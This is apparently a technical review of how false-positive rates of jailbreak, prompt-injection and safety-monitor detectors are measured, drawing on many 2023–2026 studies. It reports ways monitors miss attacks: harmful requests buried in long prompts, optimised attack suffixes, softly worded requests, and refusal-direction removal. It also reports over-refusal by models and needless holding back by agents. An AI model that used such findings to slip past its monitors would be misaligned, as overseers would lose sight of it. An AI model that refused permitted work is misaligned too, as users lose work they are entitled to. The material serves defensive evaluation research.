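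Wu and Wei built their pairs much more carefully. They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from public datasets as a real person might type them, and write a harmless twin for each that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, somebody asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and in the twin the notes are "stage money". Because Claude wrote both requests in each pair, its general style could not reveal the label.

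Even so, certain words kept appearing more often on one side. A program counted them while Claude was writing. If a word appeared only in the harmful member of at least 30 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, the program listed it for use on the harmless side of later pairs, and vice versa. After Claude had written more than half a million pairs, "never" still had an excess of 13,896 pairs on the harmful side, and "own" had an excess of 14,815 on the harmless side. Adding "my own" is a quick way to make a request about an account or a car innocent. A final round of editing reduced the imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988.

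A label check also flagged one or both members of 5.26% of the pairs. Usually, the harmful request had become too mild or unclear. Only a few flags were for harmless twins that looked harmful, the error that would inflate a false-positive rate. Anyone who rewrites 200 prompts without such checks should expect a similar or larger share of bad pairs.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Another way to expose shortcuts is to leave one dataset out of training, test the detector on it, and repeat this for every available dataset. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, did this with the 18 datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts.

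The usual method, cross-validation, mixes all the prompts and divides them into five parts. The researcher trains a classifier on four parts and tests it on the fifth, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test instead holds back one whole dataset for testing. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the LODO tests. Fomin found a gap between the two methods in all four language models tested, ranging from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

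Dataset identity alone would give an AUROC of 0.97 in a mixed test, so a score above 0.97 means little when the same datasets supply the training and test prompts. The LODO score of 0.912 can be lower because the classifier has never seen the held-out dataset and has no label to associate with it.

The false-positive rate varied far more than the AUROC. These are the rates on the five purely benign datasets at a threshold of 0.5.

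| Benign dataset left out | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 17.4% |

Each row gives the false-alarm rate of a separately trained classifier on a kind of text that was new to it, so the table does not compare a single detector on five datasets. The Enron emails caused more than 60% of the false alarms, so the overall rate of 6.8% mostly reflects errors on email.

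When the training data also included the Enron dataset, the classifier flagged only 0.8% of another 4,000 Enron emails. Leaving the dataset out of training raised the rate about 22-fold, although the two figures come from different samples. The 0.8% figure measures how well the classifier recognised Enron emails.

The other datasets probably explain the high rate on Enron. The *LLMail-Inject* contest dataset consists entirely of emails containing injections. BIPIA contains malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, and about 95% of its prompts are attacks. Without Enron, nearly all the obvious emails in the training data are malicious, so a classifier could easily learn to treat an email as evidence of an attack. Dolly is easier to classify correctly because OpenOrca and two other collections of ordinary prompts remain in the training data when it is left out.

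Copies of some Dolly or OpenOrca prompts may have remained in the training data as part of other datasets. In an audit, Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets (10.5% by Fomin's count), all of them benign prompts shared between the purely benign datasets. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copy in another, so Fomin's claim that LODO eliminates the resulting leakage seems wrong for this kind of duplicate. The lowest rates in the table may therefore be slightly too low.

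A stricter version of the test withholds a whole category of datasets from training. When Fomin withheld all five benign datasets, so that the only harmless training examples came from the mixed datasets, the average false-positive rate rose by 3.7 percentage points to 9.5%.

### Can a classifier tell which dataset a prompt came from?

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the language model's raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

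This shows that a shortcut was available, but a detector need not use all the information in its input. To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, w, with its weight when one dataset was missing, w₋ᵢ. The "retention" of a feature is the smallest of these ratios over all the datasets:

retention = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

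A value near 1 means the feature kept its weight whichever dataset was absent. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) met this definition. One of them kept only 3% of its weight after a single dataset was removed. The proportion of shortcuts depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

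Deleting the 14 features lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by 0.1 percentage points and left the gap unchanged, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore declines to claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin tried seven remedies from earlier research, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the categories of attack, and penalising the classifier during training for representations that revealed which dataset an example came from. None changed overall accuracy in the LODO tests by more than two percentage points. The best result was a gain of 0.7 points on a different language model, after removing that model's 22 shortcut features.

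Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some individual results changed much more than the average. Detection of the *LLMail-Inject* attacks improved by 21.4 points, but detection of injections in tool outputs from another dataset fell by 34.4 points. Fomin interprets this as a sign that information about the dataset partly overlaps with information about attacks, so deleting one damages the other.

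Some kinds of attack appear in only one of the datasets, which is a simpler reason to expect a gap that no remedy can close. The merged pair, for example, consists of attempts to extract a secret password. Leaving it out of training removes its style and formatting, but also nearly everything the classifier could have learned about that kind of attack. Part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 is therefore due to the difficulty of unfamiliar attacks, and LODO tests cannot measure how much. The rates on the benign datasets are ambiguous in the same way, since a classifier that flags Enron emails may have learned a misleading rule about emails or may just have been trained on too few harmless ones.

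### Harmless prompts in studies of refusal directions

Studies of how models refuse use the harmless set differently, and most don't report a false-positive rate, but topic and style can mislead them too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) popularized the standard method, which computes a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This direction also captures any difference in topic or style between the two sets. A detector that used a direction computed from AdvBench and Alpaca would give high scores to harmless questions about weapons or hacking because of their subject.

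Researchers often choose Alpaca even though they know about this problem. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025), which describes a way of making answers safer by altering activations, uses Alpaca to represent everyday interactions. *INSEP* (2026), a proposed defence against the removal of refusals, lists Alpaca as "topically distant" from its harmful prompts. After comparing different combinations of harmful and benign prompts, it chose Alpaca over two closer alternatives, one made of near misses and one matched to each harmful prompt in content. That choice may be sensible for building a working defence, because a contaminated direction can still be effective, but it is a weaker basis for saying what the direction represents.

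*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) checked its results on a second sample of 100 Alpaca prompts, and the results barely changed. This rules out an unlucky draw from Alpaca, but detecting a problem shared by all of Alpaca would require a second sample from another source.

Changing the harmful prompts while keeping the harmless ones fixed can also change the topic. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. All but one of the directions used harmless prompts from the same pool. The harmless average cancels out when two of these directions are compared, so any difference must come from the refused prompts. But those prompts differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing, and Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the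 directions might reflect topic.

Their directions were quite different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Even so, adding any of them to the model's activations produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. One possible explanation is that every direction contained the same refusal component plus a different topic component that had little effect on the model's behaviour.

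Matching the prompts is a more direct way to control for topic. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 sets of four matched prompts, with controls for both kinds of refusal it compares, to check whether shared templates explain its results. Only one study, Petrov's *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), seems to have repeated the standard method with topic-matched harmless prompts in place of Alpaca. It found that the difference between the averages shrank about tenfold and that the resulting direction no longer affected refusals.

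If that result is typical, most of the usual difference between harmful prompts and Alpaca comes from topic. But the result comes from one language model with two billion parameters and an unusual architecture, and from matched prompts that one author wrote by hand. It is also unclear whether the matched direction was a purer measure of refusal but too weak to have an effect, as Petrov believes, or whether matching removed part of the refusal signal along with the topic. Repeating the comparison on several larger models would take few resources. Until somebody does, a direction computed with Alpaca is best described as the difference between harmful prompts and Alpaca.

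### Four tests in order of effort

A words-only baseline should come first because it takes minutes and needs no access to a language model. Researchers train and test it on the same split as the detector. Wu and Wei grouped prompts that shared a conversation or template, so that near copies could not appear in both the training and test sets. A second baseline should use length alone. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.508 from length, almost exactly chance. If either baseline performs nearly as well as the detector, the dataset cannot show that the detector responds to anything beyond wording or length, and a low false-positive rate on it may only mean that the benign prompts use different words.

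A classifier trained to identify which dataset an example came from can pick up differences that word counts miss, such as layout or tone. It should use the same input as the detector. For studying false alarms, it helps to train the classifier only on benign datasets, because one trained to separate AdvBench from Alpaca may succeed by recognising harm. High accuracy in telling Dolly, OpenOrca and Enron apart can only come from topic, style or format. The classifier will be able to distinguish nearly all borrowed datasets, so it is mainly useful for finding those that are close to interchangeable. If it confuses two datasets, adding the second to a benign set that already contains the first would add little variety.

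Matched rewrites show whether the detector uses the differences in topic or style. The same person or model should write both versions in each pair, and two people should read a sample of the results. The share of harmless versions that the detector flags is its false-positive rate, but this depends on the threshold, so it is also useful to count the pairs in which the harmful version scores higher than the harmless one. With 200 pairs, a detector that ignored harm would get about 100 right, and between 86 and 114 right 95% of the time. The test doesn't require retraining, so it also works on commercial detectors that return a score.

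LODO tests come last because they require several datasets and training a new classifier for each. This is not a great burden for a simple probe, and Fomin's took a few minutes per dataset. Datasets with a common origin need to be left out together. If a benchmark contains both Enron and AESLC, for example, leaving out only one keeps emails from the same company in the training data. Reports should give the false-positive rate on each benign dataset separately, at a threshold chosen without using that dataset, because an average over Dolly and Enron doesn't show the rate on either one.

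If outsiders cannot retrain a detector, the closest substitute is to test it on a benign dataset that its developers cannot have used, such as one collected after its release. If the detector will screen email, its developers should include harmless emails in the training data and hold out a different company's emails for the test. Fomin's 17.4% illustrates the risk of training a detector on hardly any harmless email, and there is little reason to deploy a detector trained that way.

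## Carrying a threshold from one benign dataset to another

Fomin trained a new classifier for each held-out dataset. More often, people run a finished detector on different prompts but keep the threshold chosen on one benign dataset.

### How 200 benign scores become a threshold

A threshold set for a nominal false-positive rate α leaves that share of the calibration scores above it. With 200 benign prompts and α = 5%, it is the 190th-lowest score, since ten scores lie above it. In symbols, the threshold τ for a calibration set C is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores:

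τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

This works on new benign prompts if they come from the same source as the 200 calibration prompts and were selected the same way. Ignoring ties, the score of such a prompt is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 positions before, between and after the calibration scores. Eleven of those positions lie above τ, so the chance of a false alarm is 11/201, or about 5.5%.

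The argument holds however good or bad the detector is, as long as the new prompt and the calibration prompts are interchangeable ("exchangeable" in statistics). If the new prompt comes from another source, the 201 positions are no longer equally likely, and the chance of a false alarm could be anything from 0 to 100%.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a formal version. With m independent calibration points, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the realised rate is at most

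α + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For 10,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. More prompts make it smaller, but the proof holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so adding Dolly prompts does not make the margin valid for chat logs.

To see how large the error could be, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the new prompts score slightly differently from the calibration prompts.

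| New prompts' scores | FPR at a 5% threshold | FPR at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| One standard deviation higher | 26.0% | 9.2% |
| Same average, 1.5 times the spread | 13.6% | 6.0% |

The stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms in every row, but it misses its target by a larger factor. The last row also shows why comparing average scores is not enough. Two benign sets can have the same average but very different shares of prompts in the upper tail, and only the tail matters for false alarms.

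### Dolly thresholds on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this error for five detectors on four small open chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internals. One is MTK, and another is a linear probe trained on the prompts in MTK's reference bank. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which describe how training on that prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a refusal direction. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that measures only how improbable the text is.

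The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts, then ran the detectors on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat. They also measured detection on twelve families of jailbreak. These are the false-positive rates on ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
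| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed below 5%. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so a rate somewhat above 5% could be due to chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely push it above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 rates are higher than that, and most of the 20 stayed above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

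The small size of the Dolly set could also have raised the realised rate, since the ToxicChat calibration set had about 1,000 prompts. To test this, the researchers calibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set. The realised rate was still lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 did so by only 0.2 points. The researchers' check for explicit markers ruled out blatant jailbreaks as the cause, and the formula for contaminated sets suggests that subtler attacks cannot explain the results either. With Llama-2, MTK flagged 20.0% of WildChat and caught 96.5% of attacks at the same threshold. If its true false-positive rate were 5%, about 16% of the supposedly benign prompts would have to be harmful, or more if MTK caught them less often than it caught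 the published attacks.

Thresholds carried over imperfectly between ToxicChat and WildChat, but better than they did from Dolly to either one. This fits the idea that the two chat logs share some feature of real users' prompts that Dolly lacks.

### One dataset as reference, calibration and test set

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* uses Dolly for the calibration prompts, for part of MTK's reference bank and, in part of the paper, for the ordinary benign test prompts. MTK flagged 5% of those test prompts. The rank argument would predict that rate for any detector, good or bad, that is calibrated and tested on the same source.

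Using Dolly in the reference bank as well creates a further problem. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks all the prompts in the bank by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. A new Dolly prompt can have close neighbours among the bank's 300 Dolly prompts. The bank has no ToxicChat prompts, so more malicious prompts may rank ahead of a new ToxicChat prompt's nearest benign neighbours, which would make its pattern of ranks look less typical of benign prompts. This may be why Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts even after Tehabsim and colleagues had removed the duplicates.

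The shared source is probably only part of the explanation. On Llama-2, the two detectors with Dolly in their reference data had the highest rates on ToxicChat, at 23.6% and 19.8%, compared with 7.8% for both GradSafe and HiddenDetect. But GradSafe, which does not use Dolly as a reference, had the highest rate on Mistral, and windowed perplexity, which has no reference data, exceeded 12% on every model. Dolly would apparently be a poor calibration set for real users even if it were not also used as reference data. Researchers could measure how much the sharing adds by rebuilding the bank without Dolly and calibrating on Dolly again. Tehabsim and colleagues' controlled changes to the bank replaced only malicious prompts, so they did not test this.

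A comparison with OR-Bench, the hard-benign set, also suggests that the contents of the bank matter. In the original MTK experiments with Llama-2, the detector flagged only 2% of OR-Bench at a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues, using their own Dolly threshold, found a rate of 23.6% on ToxicChat. The detector flagged ordinary users' prompts about twelve times as often as prompts written to cause false alarms. The most likely reason is that the bank contained 200 OR-Bench prompts and none from a chat log.

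Choosing different sources for training and calibration can cause the opposite problem. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that scores prompts from 0 to 1. An early version used harmless training prompts from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and set the thresholds on WildChat. The thresholds rose above 0.99, and one of the fine-tuned classifiers performed worse than the original. Presumably the training had not taught the classifiers to give WildChat's prompts low scores, so only a very high threshold could keep false alarms to 1%.

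Karne solved this by taking the harmless training prompts from WildChat too, with no overlap between the two sets. That is reasonable for a service whose users resemble WildChat's. For any other service, it repeats the setup that made Dolly thresholds too low, because the classifier has learned to give low scores to the kind of prompt used to set its threshold.

### What recalibration costs in detection

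In Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, but detection fell. The table gives the average over the twelve attack families for the two Llama models.

| Detector | Llama-2, Dolly threshold | Llama-2, ToxicChat threshold | Llama-3, Dolly threshold | Llama-3, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
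| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |

Recalibration lowered the linear probe's detection rate on Llama-2 from 95.4% to 70.5%. The probe itself did not get worse, since the higher rate had come with false alarms on 19.8% of ToxicChat. If a paper reported 95.4% detection beside a 5% false-positive rate measured on Dolly, both numbers would be correct, but no chatbot with users like ToxicChat's could achieve them together.

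The drop was larger for some attacks. The nanoGCG family of attacks adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 such prompts at the Dolly threshold and 18 at the ToxicChat threshold. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1% on ToxicChat, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK on Llama-2 caught 12.5%.

Only one Dolly threshold, the one for HiddenDetect on Mistral, was too strict for ToxicChat. HiddenDetect caught 3.7% of attacks with that threshold and still only 9.4% after recalibration.

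Raising the threshold based on the wrong data can also reduce detection without preventing false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies guardrails that flag AI agents' replies based on text similarity. For each of two models, Luna and Sol, the calibration rule produced a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies. On harmless tasks with new request templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Detection of real problems in Luna's replies fell from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

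An earlier evaluation in the same study had used shared templates for calibration and testing. The guardrail raised no false alarms there, though it also missed all 13 of the cases it should have caught. A developer who looked only at harmless replies from familiar templates would have thought it was working perfectly. (The templates and formats changed together, so the study cannot tell which of them caused the new false alarms.)

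### Chat logs and agent tasks

Calibrating on real users' prompts is safer than calibrating on Dolly, but one chat log is not always a good substitute for another. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat, then built a second pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same filters. The monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the second pool. When set to flag 1% of the LMSYS pool instead, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

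Several differences between the pools could explain the increase. English prompts made up 79% of the LMSYS pool and 46% of the WildChat pool, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained placeholders for deleted personal details. Contamination is also more plausible here than it was for Dolly because the gap is much smaller. If the monitors caught 90% of harmful prompts, the whole increase would require about 1% to 3% of the LMSYS pool to be harmful. Karne had dropped conversations marked as toxic, but the LMSYS labels came from OpenAI's 2023 filter, which missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. Reading a few hundred of the flagged prompts would probably show what caused the increase.

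When a threshold is used to monitor agents, its false-alarm rate can shift even within one benchmark. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set an activation monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. On the test tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the test tasks were interchangeable with those used to set the threshold, 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance about once in 570 attempts, even allowing for the threshold's imprecision.

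*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found much larger errors for models that read images as well as text. Thresholds set to flag 5% of benign examples in one safety dataset flagged up to 79.5% in another for a Qwen model, and up to 67.3% for a smaller model, SmolVLM2. In the other direction, no rate exceeded 22%. Resetting the threshold on the second dataset's benign examples restored the target rate, but the study tested the new threshold on the same examples it used to set it, which guaranteed this result.

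### Google's weights for different false alarms

Many monitors have no nominal false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and 5 for the share of attacks missed.

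The reasoning was that real attacks are very rare, so the probe should almost never interrupt ordinary users, but an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The threshold was therefore chosen to minimise 50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR). Raising it was worthwhile if it lost fewer than ten percentage points of detection for each point of false alarms it removed. The data used to choose the threshold contained only short prompts, which were either ordinary or attacks.

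The probe the researchers selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, but 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. Students and security staff would account for a large share of its false alarms, much as chemists would with Anthropic's classifiers. The researchers explicitly accepted this and published the weights.

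### How prompt length changes the rate

None of the data used to set the thresholds was long. To test the effect of length, Kramár and colleagues used the coding requests they had padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens, and attacks lengthened the same way. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on shorter prompts.

| Probe | Short coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
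|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |

The results depend on how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. The linear probe averages them. When a harmful request takes up one line in a library of code, it barely changes the average, so the probe misses the attack. Its low false-positive rate on long prompts therefore doesn't make it useful. The attention probe uses a weighted average and mostly has the same problem.

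MultiMax has several scoring "heads". For each one it takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt, and then adds these maxima together. A buried attack still stands out, but every additional token is another chance for a harmless prompt to get a high score. If a short prompt has a false-alarm probability p and a long one amounts to k independent short ones, the long prompt's probability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

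For the 20-head MultiMax probe, p = 1.12% and a rate of 82.14% give a k of about 153. The tokens in a codebase are not independent, so k only describes the size of the effect. For the selected probe, the same calculation gives a k below 2. That probe averages over windows of ten tokens, with weights, and uses the highest average, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

The 82.14% result should not count against every probe that uses a maximum. MultiMax with 10 heads flagged 7.76%, and results for such probes varied a lot between training runs. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on short prompts, which is a weak predictor of how it will handle long ones. Few real prompts are close to 900,000 tokens long, so most users would see a smaller effect.

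Adding long prompts to the training data kept both kinds of error low, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. A cheaper option might be to set a separate threshold for each range of prompt lengths, using benign prompts from that range. This could help the 20-head MultiMax probe, which missed no long attacks, so its threshold for long prompts may be able to go higher without missing any. It would help the linear probe little if long attacks and long harmless prompts get nearly the same average score.

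### When the ranking of detectors survives

If a change of benign data raised every detector's false-positive rate by the same factor, researchers could still use a borrowed dataset to choose the best detector. Tehabsim and colleagues' results for Llama-3 roughly fit this pattern. At the Dolly thresholds, MTK, the linear probe and GradSafe had similar false-positive rates on ToxicChat, between 11.0% and 12.4%. Recalibration reduced their detection rates by similar amounts, and all five detectors stayed in the same order.

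On Llama-2, MTK ranked first with Dolly thresholds but third with ToxicChat thresholds, behind the linear probe and GradSafe. With Dolly thresholds, MTK flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat and GradSafe flagged 7.8%, so much of MTK's lead in detection came from a looser threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a general ranking, because they adapted HiddenDetect and, for every model except Llama-2, GradSafe. The reversal on Llama-2 does not depend on either adaptation, since the linear probe also overtook MTK.

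Karne's monitors swapped ranks when the benign set changed, even though both sets were chat logs. The test used 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The table shows how many of these requests each monitor missed at a 1% threshold.

| Monitor | Missed, WildChat threshold | Missed, LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
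| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Qwen3Guard dropped from third place to joint last, while Latent Guard rose from fifth to third. The same two monitors led with either threshold but swapped places, which means less because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts vary between runs. Llama Guard 3 was last or joint last with both thresholds. Karne's main finding also held with both, as all seven monitors caught a larger share of the softly worded requests that the model refused than of those it answered.

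Large differences between detectors are therefore more likely than small ones to persist when the benign data changes, but even a large difference can be missed with the wrong benign data. Google's linear probe and 20-head MultiMax probe had false-positive rates of 1.05% and 1.12% on short coding prompts, but 0.5% and 82.14% on long ones. Testing more short prompts would not have revealed this gap.

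The ranking of detectors also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. When Kramár and colleagues reduced that weight from 5 to 1, the attention probe rose from ninth place out of 16 to third out of 15, although it now missed 92% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job, fell from first place to eighth.

To check whether a ranking of detectors depends on the benign data, researchers can set every detector to the same realised false-positive rate on one benign set, compare detection rates, and repeat this for each of the other sets. If the same detector ranks first every time, the choice among those sets doesn't affect which detector comes out best. If the top detector changes, as it did on Llama-2, researchers should use the ranking from the set that most resembles the target population.

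## Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

Even a benign set that closely resembles the target population may help little in comparing how models refuse, because models answer nearly all ordinary requests. If only 1% of harmless requests sound dangerous, a model that refuses half of those and answers everything else refuses 0.5% of harmless requests overall. More than a third of random samples of 200 requests would contain no refusals.

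*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests how well models understand and modify laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and four other models refused none of its 1,490 requests, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106, or 7.1%. Ordinary requests can therefore identify a model that refuses unusually often, but they cannot rank the other eight, which might still differ a great deal in how often they refuse harmless questions about poisons.

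### How researchers write the prompts

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. All of them use the vocabulary of harmful requests. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", or apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds. Others ask about video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers used dictionaries and GPT-4 to find examples, but relied on their own judgement to label each question as clearly safe.

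They also made small edits to produce 200 harmful counterparts, for example by replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

In 2023, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues suspect models had learned to react to words such as "killing" regardless of context. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to stock apologies in the training examples. Models trained on the reasons for a refusal, without the apology, refused fewer harmless prompts.

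GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 questions, or 6.4%, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters. Without that type of question, the rate would have been 3 in 225, or 1.3%. Röttger and colleagues call these questions contrived. An overall XSTest score therefore depends heavily on the decision to write 25 questions of every type, regardless of how often people ask them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other language models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. When they rejected a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in if the three models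 judged the answer safe. This step is questionable, since a harmless answer doesn't prove that the prompt was harmless. The process produced 80,000 prompts.

Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts the panel passed are harmful. In a comparison with expert labels, the panel passed 16% of harmful prompts and 96% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 1,000 candidates are harmful, the panel passes 16 harmful and 864 harmless prompts, and 16/880 is about 1.8%.

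OR-Bench also includes OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Selecting prompts this way raises the share of harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. If 1.8% of the full set is harmful, and a harmful prompt is five times as likely as a harmless one to be selected, then 8.4% of the hard set is harmful.

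The selection also raises refusal rates. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard one. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use, but Mixtral generated that set to provoke refusals too. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% of the hard prompts, even though it was one of the three models whose majority vote had approved them. The other two may have outvoted it on some, but it probably refused many that it had classified as safe.

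### What current models refuse

The older benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including newer sets such as EvoRefuse (2025), and gave them to six current models in August 2026. Of these prompts, 5,914 came from sets meant to be benign. Jordan describes the classic over-refusal benchmarks as close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. Models may have become better at reading context, or developers may have trained on prompts that have been public for years, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

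Models still differ widely in how often they refuse specialised requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from a human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The labels "benign", "borderline" and "dual-use" come from databases and official lists, so nobody had to judge the prompts one by one. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on the same 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

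That range is not a range of false-positive rates, because a cautious policy might well refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. But J treats refusing a dual-use request as correct. One of those requests is for a protein that binds to a staphylococcal toxin, and a researcher might want such a protein for a treatment.

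Small changes in the set-up can also greatly change the refusal rate. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three other companies' models varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points.

For agents, the equivalent of a refusal is holding back from an action. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) contains 106 workplace cases in which an agent must either proceed or hold back, and about half are meant to provoke needless caution. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded and proceeded in 1.0% of those where they should have held back. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly held back in 11 of 55 cases with reasoning set to high and in 13 of 55 with reasoning off.

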